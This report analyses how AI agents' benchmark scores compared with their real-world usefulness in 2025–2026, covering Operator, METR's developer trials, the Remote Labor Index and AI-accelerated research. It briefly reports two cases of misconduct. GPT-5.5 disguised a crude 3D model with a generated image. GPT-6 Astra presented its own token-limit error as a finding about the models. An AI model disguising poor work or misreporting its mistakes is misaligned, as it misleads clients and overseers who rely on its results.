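OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes it as an agent that types, clicks and scrolls in its own browser. The model behind it looks at a screenshot, reasons about the next step, acts with a virtual mouse and keyboard, and takes another screenshot. Operator needs no special connection to a website, so in principle it can use any page that a person can.

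OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) gives the model's scores at launch.

| Benchmark | Operator's model | Best earlier agent | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop applications) | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
| WebArena (offline imitations of shops, forums and similar sites) | 58.1% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 87.0% | 87.0% | Not given |

On the two web benchmarks, the model did no better, or barely better, than earlier agents built only for browsing. Its big improvement was on OSWorld, though it still failed more than 60% of the tasks there. Its highest score, on WebVoyager, is the least informative because most of that benchmark's tasks are relatively simple.

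OpenAI also published a small set of trials, chosen to show the product's strengths and weaknesses.

| Task | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Enter a shopping list in a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a deal on a particular soda and check whether it is gluten-free | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall, with exact times and a hint to use the site's filters | 8 |
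| Find the same concert hall without the hint or the end time | 3 |
| Format a short text in an unfamiliar editor | 4 |
| Find an energy-efficient townhouse in Seattle within a budget | 3 |

The concert hall is the most instructive case. A customer who already knows how the website works can get a good result but has less need of an agent. Ten attempts is a small sample, and even if the wording made no difference, a gap as large as 8 versus 3 would occur about 7% of the time.

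Operator's permissions limited it further, because a user could not hand over a job and leave. The model asked for confirmation before it placed an order or sent an email, and handed control back to the user for login details. It declined banking transactions, and on sensitive sites such as email it worked only while the user watched. These precautions were sensible because Operator failed often and a malicious website might try to manipulate it.

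On July 17, 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent" and said it would close Operator's separate website within weeks. Operator's abilities remained available in a much more widely used product, so the merger isn't evidence that Operator failed.

### Why coding agents did better

Coding agents became part of their users' daily work sooner. METR (2026) observed growing use of Claude Code and Codex among open-source developers throughout 2025, and put Claude Code's share of all commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub at about 4% by February 2026. That share measures use, not the value of the changes.

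Several differences between the two kinds of product probably contributed. A coding agent reads and writes text, which language models do best, while Operator had to find the right button in an image. Tests show whether a coding agent's change works, both on the job and during reinforcement learning, but an agent searching a property website gets no signal that it has overlooked a better house. Coding mistakes are also easier to undo, since a faulty change can stay in a draft until someone reviews it, whereas a sent email can't be recalled.

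Computer use has since improved a great deal. The best OSWorld score is now well above the human rate, and on the harder OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. In a simulation of waiting times, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Operator's 38.1% comes from the original OSWorld, so comparing it with the OSWorld 2.0 scores doesn't show how much agents have improved since early 2025.

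### A trial with experienced developers

A popular tool doesn't necessarily save time. METR tested whether AI tools do in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, using data from February to June 2025. It paid the developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. They described each task before starting it, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took. Their main tool was Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

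Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers, however, thought that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). Random assignment makes the measured result more credible than their impression, because it prevents developers from saving AI for the tasks where they expect it to help.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour is based on how long tasks take someone new to the project, so it can be consistent with the slowdown. A developer who knows the code may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a newcomer an hour, and can easily spend that long explaining it to the model and reading the result. The trial therefore provides little evidence about beginners, or about experts working in code they have never seen.

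### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR paid developers $50 an hour, less than in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
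| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include no change. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

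Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and one task that it shortens from 20 hours to two. AI then cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. But if the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no benefit.

Other problems were harder to correct for. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced different work with AI, such as more documentation or tests, so the times with and without AI weren't always for the same work.

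METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than the raw figures, though it notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries a correction that deliberately leans towards large effects for the missing work and gets a speedup of 20%, which its author doesn't offer as a best guess.

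In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. The refusals may be better evidence for this than the measured times, since people turned down paid work on tasks they chose themselves rather than give up their tools. But the developers in the first trial also liked AI, and they misjudged its effect. The two trials most clearly support the conclusion that, by late 2025, coding tools no longer slowed experts down by a fifth. How much time the tools saved is still unknown. METR has since tried using a survey to ask separately about speed and the value of the work, but METR (2026) warns that people have trouble answering such questions accurately.

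### Tests compared with human reviewers

One cause of lost time is code that passes its tests but isn't good enough to use. METR first studied this with 18 tasks and one model, and its own staff reviewed the code. For a larger study, METR (2026) hired four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, who reviewed 296 code changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, an instruction that favoured the models.

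Reviewers differ in taste, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the automatic tests, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. Maintainers rejected some changes over style or a project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

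The reasons for failure changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models. A benchmark that only runs tests would have missed most of these differences.

As with messy tasks, whether the gap is growing matters for forecasts. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So there is good evidence for a gap but very little on whether it is widening.

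The comparison is also harsher on the agents than real work would be, because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. When METR had maintainers review changes that failed the tests, it found a valid one on only one of 27 problems. OpenAI found many more overly strict tests when it audited problems that o3 had trouble with. It explains that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, not to accept every correct solution.

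### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses human evaluators instead of automatic tests. It contains 240 projects that clients once paid freelancers to do, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and the evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

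When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of its projects, or six. About a month later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
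| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The last three figures are from Anthropic's comparison, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that this figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation.

The record rose from 4.2% in mid-June 2026 to almost four times that in less than a month, which surprised people close to the benchmark. In mid-June, Scale AI's Udari Madhushani Sehwag had said she didn't expect rapid improvement, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). She called reliability the main bottleneck and said agents could do parts of a project but often misread the brief, left parts out or failed to fit them together.

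Part of that jump came from a better setup. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the new models ran in Claude Code or Codex with an added tool for operating desktop software, and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, reviewed the work and sent it back until it met the client's standards or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. Nobody ran the older models this way, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the models themselves. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, but with three times the budget.

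The RLI results don't fit the time-horizon model. On METR's tasks, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, but on the RLI their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Transcribing music is quick for a trained person, but agents still couldn't do it. They took minutes to finish some programming and digital art work that would take a person hours. A horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't predict which freelance projects an agent will complete.

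Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge that inspects the files as a client would. The center adjusted the judge until its verdicts on earlier models' work matched those of human evaluators, who had accepted 3.3% of that work. It then used the judge to evaluate two new models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
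| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores were two to three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the room. Noticing this requires opening the 3D file in the right program and looking at it, and agents are still poor at that kind of work. Automatic scores can therefore become less accurate as models improve, because better models produce work whose faults are harder to see.

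### From a benchmark score to a useful product

Reliability has improved more clearly than anything else that separates a high score from a useful product. The best RLI score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Epoch AI's Brand and Burnham (2026) expected RLI to track practical value, but they caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean agents can take over whole jobs.

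Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that an employee's work would have to meet. This still counts as failing each task, because someone has to find and fix the rest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented this as a finding about the models. The one exception was making basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually does acceptably at the first attempt, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the employee standard.

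Missing context explains some of these failures. An employee knows what colleagues expect without reading it in a brief. Giving a model examples only partly makes up for the missing context. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many graphics in its house style, and the model still produced a cluttered chart where a designer made a simple one. The rise in the RLI isn't evidence that agents are getting better at handling missing context, since its projects come with a complete brief.

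There is less evidence about permissions. Operator's restrictions limited the risk of mistakes by keeping a person involved, and a company can relax them only if the agent follows the company's rules unsupervised. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of this ability, in which agents work through simulated nine-hour days under an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. No agent of 2025 has a published result on the same test, so these figures don't show how fast agents are improving at it. The test is also a simulation, so it can't establish how much access real companies will grant.

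Prices fell in 2026, at least for the same amount of computation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that typical workloads cost 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released two months later, cut the price per million tokens from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output. Together, these cuts would make a task about 40% cheaper if the number of tokens stayed the same.

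Newer models often use more tokens, though. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) cites measurements in which Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times as much as the median model and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That is cheap for work that would take an expert a day, but too slow and expensive for a quick question. If every Fable 5 run on the RLI had used its full $150 limit, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with a median project value of $200. Most runs stayed below the limit, so the real figure was lower, but price was still a serious obstacle for small commissions in mid-2026.

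The cost of checking depends on reliability. Suppose a person needs time $T$ to do a project and time $c$ to check the agent's version, and does the whole project by hand whenever the agent's version, which is acceptable with probability $s$, turns out to be unusable. Using the agent saves time if

$$c + (1-s)\,T < T, \qquad \text{that is, if } c < sT$$

For the median RLI project of 11.5 hours, this gives the following limits. Success on the RLI hardly depends on a project's length, so using the overall rates is reasonable.

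| Best agent | Acceptable work | Longest check that still saves time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 17 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 4 hours 45 minutes |

In 2025, a client would have had to judge an 11.5-hour project in 17 minutes, which is hardly possible for an animation or a set of architectural drawings. With Fable 5.2, the client has easily enough time for a careful review. The calculation leaves out the agent's price and treats flawed work as worthless, although a person can often repair it. It also assumes the checker notices every failure. Checking hasn't obviously become quicker, and pictures like GPT-5.5's fake room suggest it may take longer as agents get better at making bad work look good.

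## Measurements from inside AI companies

Companies that build agents also use them for their own research, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each let outsiders see some measurements of that work. At OpenAI and Google, agents were reliable only on research tasks that take a person about ten minutes. That seems hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

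### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, looked at researchers' real sessions with coding agents instead of test tasks. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI agent judged whether each had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

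A second study with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), takes its subtitle from a common phrase for AI's uneven abilities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

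Benchmarks are biased towards tasks that a program can score, which measurements based on real requests avoid. Even when METR (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real software issues, it could only use issues that came with tests by the original developer.

Measurements based on real requests have their own biases, however, which would mostly make agents look better than they are. Researchers don't give agents a random sample of their work, and the sessions with a clear outcome are probably the tidier ones. An AI judge can also be too generous, as the one for the Remote Labor Index was.

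### Horizons of about ten minutes

Google released comparable figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The technology writer Naam compares both companies' results with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models' 80% horizon on September 1. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

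OpenAI's 50% horizon must be far longer than its 80% horizon. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks that take about 2 hours and 50 minutes, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve like METR's through these two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 10 minutes. The 80% horizon is then 9% as long as the 50% horizon, compared with about a quarter as long on METR's tasks.

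The uneven results across different kinds of work would produce such a flat curve, because if agents nearly always fail at some jobs, even the quick tasks include enough failures to push the average success rate below 80%.

### From index scores to hours

Naam's main comparison uses benchmark and internal results for the same models. He estimates that their 80% horizons are 33 times as long on benchmarks as in internal measurements for OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google. If the internal horizons are again 12 and 9 minutes, the benchmark-based ones are a little over six hours. The larger ratios of 133 and 177 overstate the gap between benchmarks and real work because they also reflect how far the best models are ahead of the ones the companies measured.

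The benchmark side comes from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Converting such a score into a time horizon relies on a pattern that a user of the forum LessWrong describes: dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that a linear rise in the index corresponds to an exponential rise in the horizon. In symbols,

$$h(E) = h_0 \cdot 2^{(E-E_0)/k}$$

where $E$ is the model's score, $h_0$ is the horizon of a reference model with score $E_0$, and $k$ is the number of points per doubling. A forecaster estimates $k$ from models that have both a score and a measured horizon, then uses the formula for a model that has only a score.

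The relationship between index score and time horizon is loose for individual models. GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the index and had a horizon of about 5 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 and had a horizon of about 57 minutes, which is one doubling for every 3.7 points. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, which scored 149, the horizon on METR's original tasks rose only from 59 to 110 minutes, or one doubling for every 10 points. Fitting many models at once averages out some of these differences, but the estimate for any one model could still be wrong by a factor of two or more.

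The 26.7-hour figure looks too high for another reason. If 80% horizons are about a quarter as long as 50% horizons, it implies a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours in September. In November, METR estimated the best models' horizon at about a working week using its new tasks. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the earlier task set, so there was little solid data for fitting a conversion at that length. METR's tasks are more informative in the range of the six-hour estimates.

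Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon should have slightly more than doubled. The gap's growth is less well established than its size, because the data cover only four months at one company and the requests changed during the year. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work. If they asked for harder things because the agents had improved, the measured horizon would rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

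### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. The ECI does add error, as the figures for o3 show, but a two- or threefold error would not remove a 33-fold gap. A stronger version of this objection concerns the success rate. At 50% success, the benchmark-based horizon for OpenAI's models would be about 26 hours and the internal one a little over two hours, which would shrink the gap to about 12-fold. Much of the 33-fold gap therefore reflects how uneven agents are, although the remaining gap is still large.

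Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of other companies. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own index scores. It would matter more for whether the short horizons apply to the whole industry. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Nobody can convert this into a horizon without knowing the lengths of those tasks. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and wants companies to compete on transparency.

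The third objection is that some requests may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no fix, or to make an idea work that can't. A simple model shows why this matters so much at 80% success. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 26 hours on feasible tasks, its success rate on them follows METR's curve with a slope of 1, and it always fails the impossible ones.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
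|---|---|---|
| None | 26 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 10% | 21 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 15% | 18 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 19% | 16 hours | 20 minutes |
| 20% or more | 16 hours or less | None |

If just over 19% of requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall to 12 minutes even for an agent as capable as its benchmark scores suggest. But that agent would still complete about 73% of tasks that take two to four hours, whereas OpenAI's agents completed 46%. Impossible requests may explain a good part of the gap in the 80% horizon, but the agents must also be weaker on real work than on benchmarks.

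### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic measured how fast the company improves its models. METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free tokens.

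METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

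The estimate also depends on how one interprets a short series of scores. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, during this period, and dprkay fitted a one-time jump at that point followed by a steeper line. The later line is 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change begins ten weeks after the first Mythos model. In this interpretation, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old speed.

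Mowshowitz (2026) comments on METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone would fit a single jump with no change in speed. Adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR's time horizons give little support for a doubling in speed. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate when the index rises steadily, progress at twice the speed should halve the doubling time. The horizon doubled every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, so it should since have doubled about every 57 days, or every 81 days if progress sped up by the industry-wide factor of 1.4. The doubling time from November is about 110 days. That figure comes from different tasks and may average over older models, so it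 doesn't contradict the result for Anthropic, but an acceleration of that size should eventually show up in time horizons.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, and everything else alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

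The remaining factor is compute for experiments, which Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers a likely driver of the acceleration. His earlier formula for software progress gives research labor an exponent of 0.55 and research compute one of 0.45. If Anthropic had twice as much of both as in the earlier period, progress would be twice as fast, but labor would account for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, even if all of the extra labor came from AI. Some of the extra labor came from people, however. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year.

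Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Assuming the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every model he tried. Others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, under Tadepalli's formula doubling research labor would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast ($2^{0.55}$) if compute for experiments stayed the same. Labor alone would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace.

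### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check METR's 80% estimate against the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

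Readers can still check the benchmark result, as dprkay did with alternative trend lines, but that result can't separate AI's contribution from other causes. METR quotes an unnamed Anthropic researcher who prefers an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic removed the explanation. Readers also can't check METR's finding that no bottleneck seemed likely to stop further acceleration, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

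The redactions don't show that the hidden evidence is weak. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR considers this less than ideal. It also warns that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

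*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

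Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a more cautious claim about an earlier date. It says the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The public evidence gives a range of 1.3 to 3, so it can't show whether the true figure is above or below two.

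### Why short horizons and faster research are compatible

An agent can speed up research without being reliable enough to work alone. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes because the intern works under human direction. A researcher can correct it partway through a task, reject a bad result or do the task by hand, and none of these cases counts as a success for the agent alone.

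As with freelance projects, delegating saves time if giving instructions and checking the work take less time than the task's length multiplied by the success rate. The table uses the rough curve fitted above to OpenAI's results.

| Time a person would need | Success rate on the curve | Longest time for instructions and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 61% | 37 minutes |
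| 3 hours | 45% | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| 8 hours | 32% | 2 hours 32 minutes |

The value for eight hours is an extrapolation, and the calculation assumes that failed work has no value. Even so, delegating a three-hour task would save time at a success rate far below 80%, provided the researcher can judge the result in less than about 75 minutes. AI researchers can often do this, because an experiment can show whether a change helped. They can also learn which tasks to delegate, and give agents the training-run checks but not the complex inference code.

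Researchers can run many agents at once. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The typical user consumed more than $600 of tokens a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Some of that work must have failed, but a failed run takes little of a researcher's time if the failure is easy to spot.

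People still limit the overall pace. If agents speed up a share $f$ of the work by a factor $k$, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast, the researcher works 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the pace. For this reason, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. In its data for August, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change.

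The field may also speed up less than individual researchers do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that researchers have become more productive for years while science has slowed by most measures, and that AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. METR's result for Anthropic suggests that something beyond individual productivity has sped up, since AECI measures the finished models. But it measures them on well-specified tasks, which Narayanan expects AI to take over first, leaving people the jobs that nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

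The acceleration could compound, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. The strength of this feedback depends on what agents get better at. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling the pace again without more compute for experiments would take another 3.5-fold increase in effective research labor. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their current speed, even infinitely fast agents could raise a researcher's output only fivefold.

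## What forecasters expected and how their forecasts did

In early 2025, the case for rapid breakthroughs already included the idea that AI would speed up AI research. That idea was the most speculative part, and the case for fast progress in 2025 didn't depend on it.

### The case for rapid breakthroughs

In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*, a July 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives three arguments for fast progress that he had found fairly compelling when OpenAI announced o3. First, RL compute was still low, so companies could multiply it quickly. Second, OpenAI seemed to have concentrated on RL for single-turn problems, so training agents on long programming tasks might bring large gains. Third, bigger pretraining runs might still help a lot, because earlier ones had gone wrong for fairly random reasons.

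Other premises strengthened the case for fast progress. A program can check code automatically, so companies could train models directly on useful work instead of training them on puzzles and hoping the skill would carry over. Small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. There were signs in METR's data that horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024, instead of every seven.

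The most ambitious forecasters also accounted for AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

These premises support a forecast of fast progress on programming tasks that can be checked automatically, but none of them is about customers. Forecasters who also expected agents to change what companies produce had to assume that agents would be reliable on work that can't be checked automatically.

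### The case for slower progress

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed that last assumption in June 2025 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He argues that large companies are holding back because it is hard to get humanlike work out of language models, not because their managers are too stodgy. He attributes this difficulty partly to the fact that the models don't keep learning on the job.

By July, Greenblatt had lowered his expectations for several reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat worse than the optimistic case implied, and OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3 at programming. He also now thought OpenAI had trained o3 on software engineering more than he had assumed, so o3 already included some of the gains he had thought were still to come.

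xAI seemed to have scaled up RL a great deal, yet a reply to his post notes that Grok 4 was hardly better than o3. Its 50% horizon was 1.83 hours compared with 1.54, and its 80% horizon was shorter, at 15 minutes compared with 20. Greenblatt gave this less weight because xAI might simply have done the training badly.

Another reply is that people can give up on a forecast too early. In 2020, someone might have predicted that companies would turn language models into mass-market chatbots. By mid-2022 this hadn't happened, and some well-informed people wondered whether the models had stopped improving, but such chatbots appeared within months.

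### Which premises held up

| Premise | By the end of 2025 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RL could grow quickly from a low base | Yes, with steady gains but no huge jump | No slowdown in time horizons yet |
| Automatic checks make programming easy to train | Yes | Yes, and agents completed some very large projects |
| Small gains in reliability lengthen tasks | Partly, since agents failed some short tasks every time | Still partly |
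| The faster trend since 2024 would continue | Yes | Yes |
| Bigger or better pretraining would help a lot | Little sign of it | Yes, at OpenAI since February 2026 |
| AI would speed up AI research | Not shown | Probably, at Anthropic |

The premise about automatic checks has the best record. By March 2026, agents had written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would take a person weeks or months. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) argues that agents also do well on such projects partly because the work is easy to split up and delegate. If so, they will do less well on a long project that one person has to understand as a whole, even if a program can check the result.

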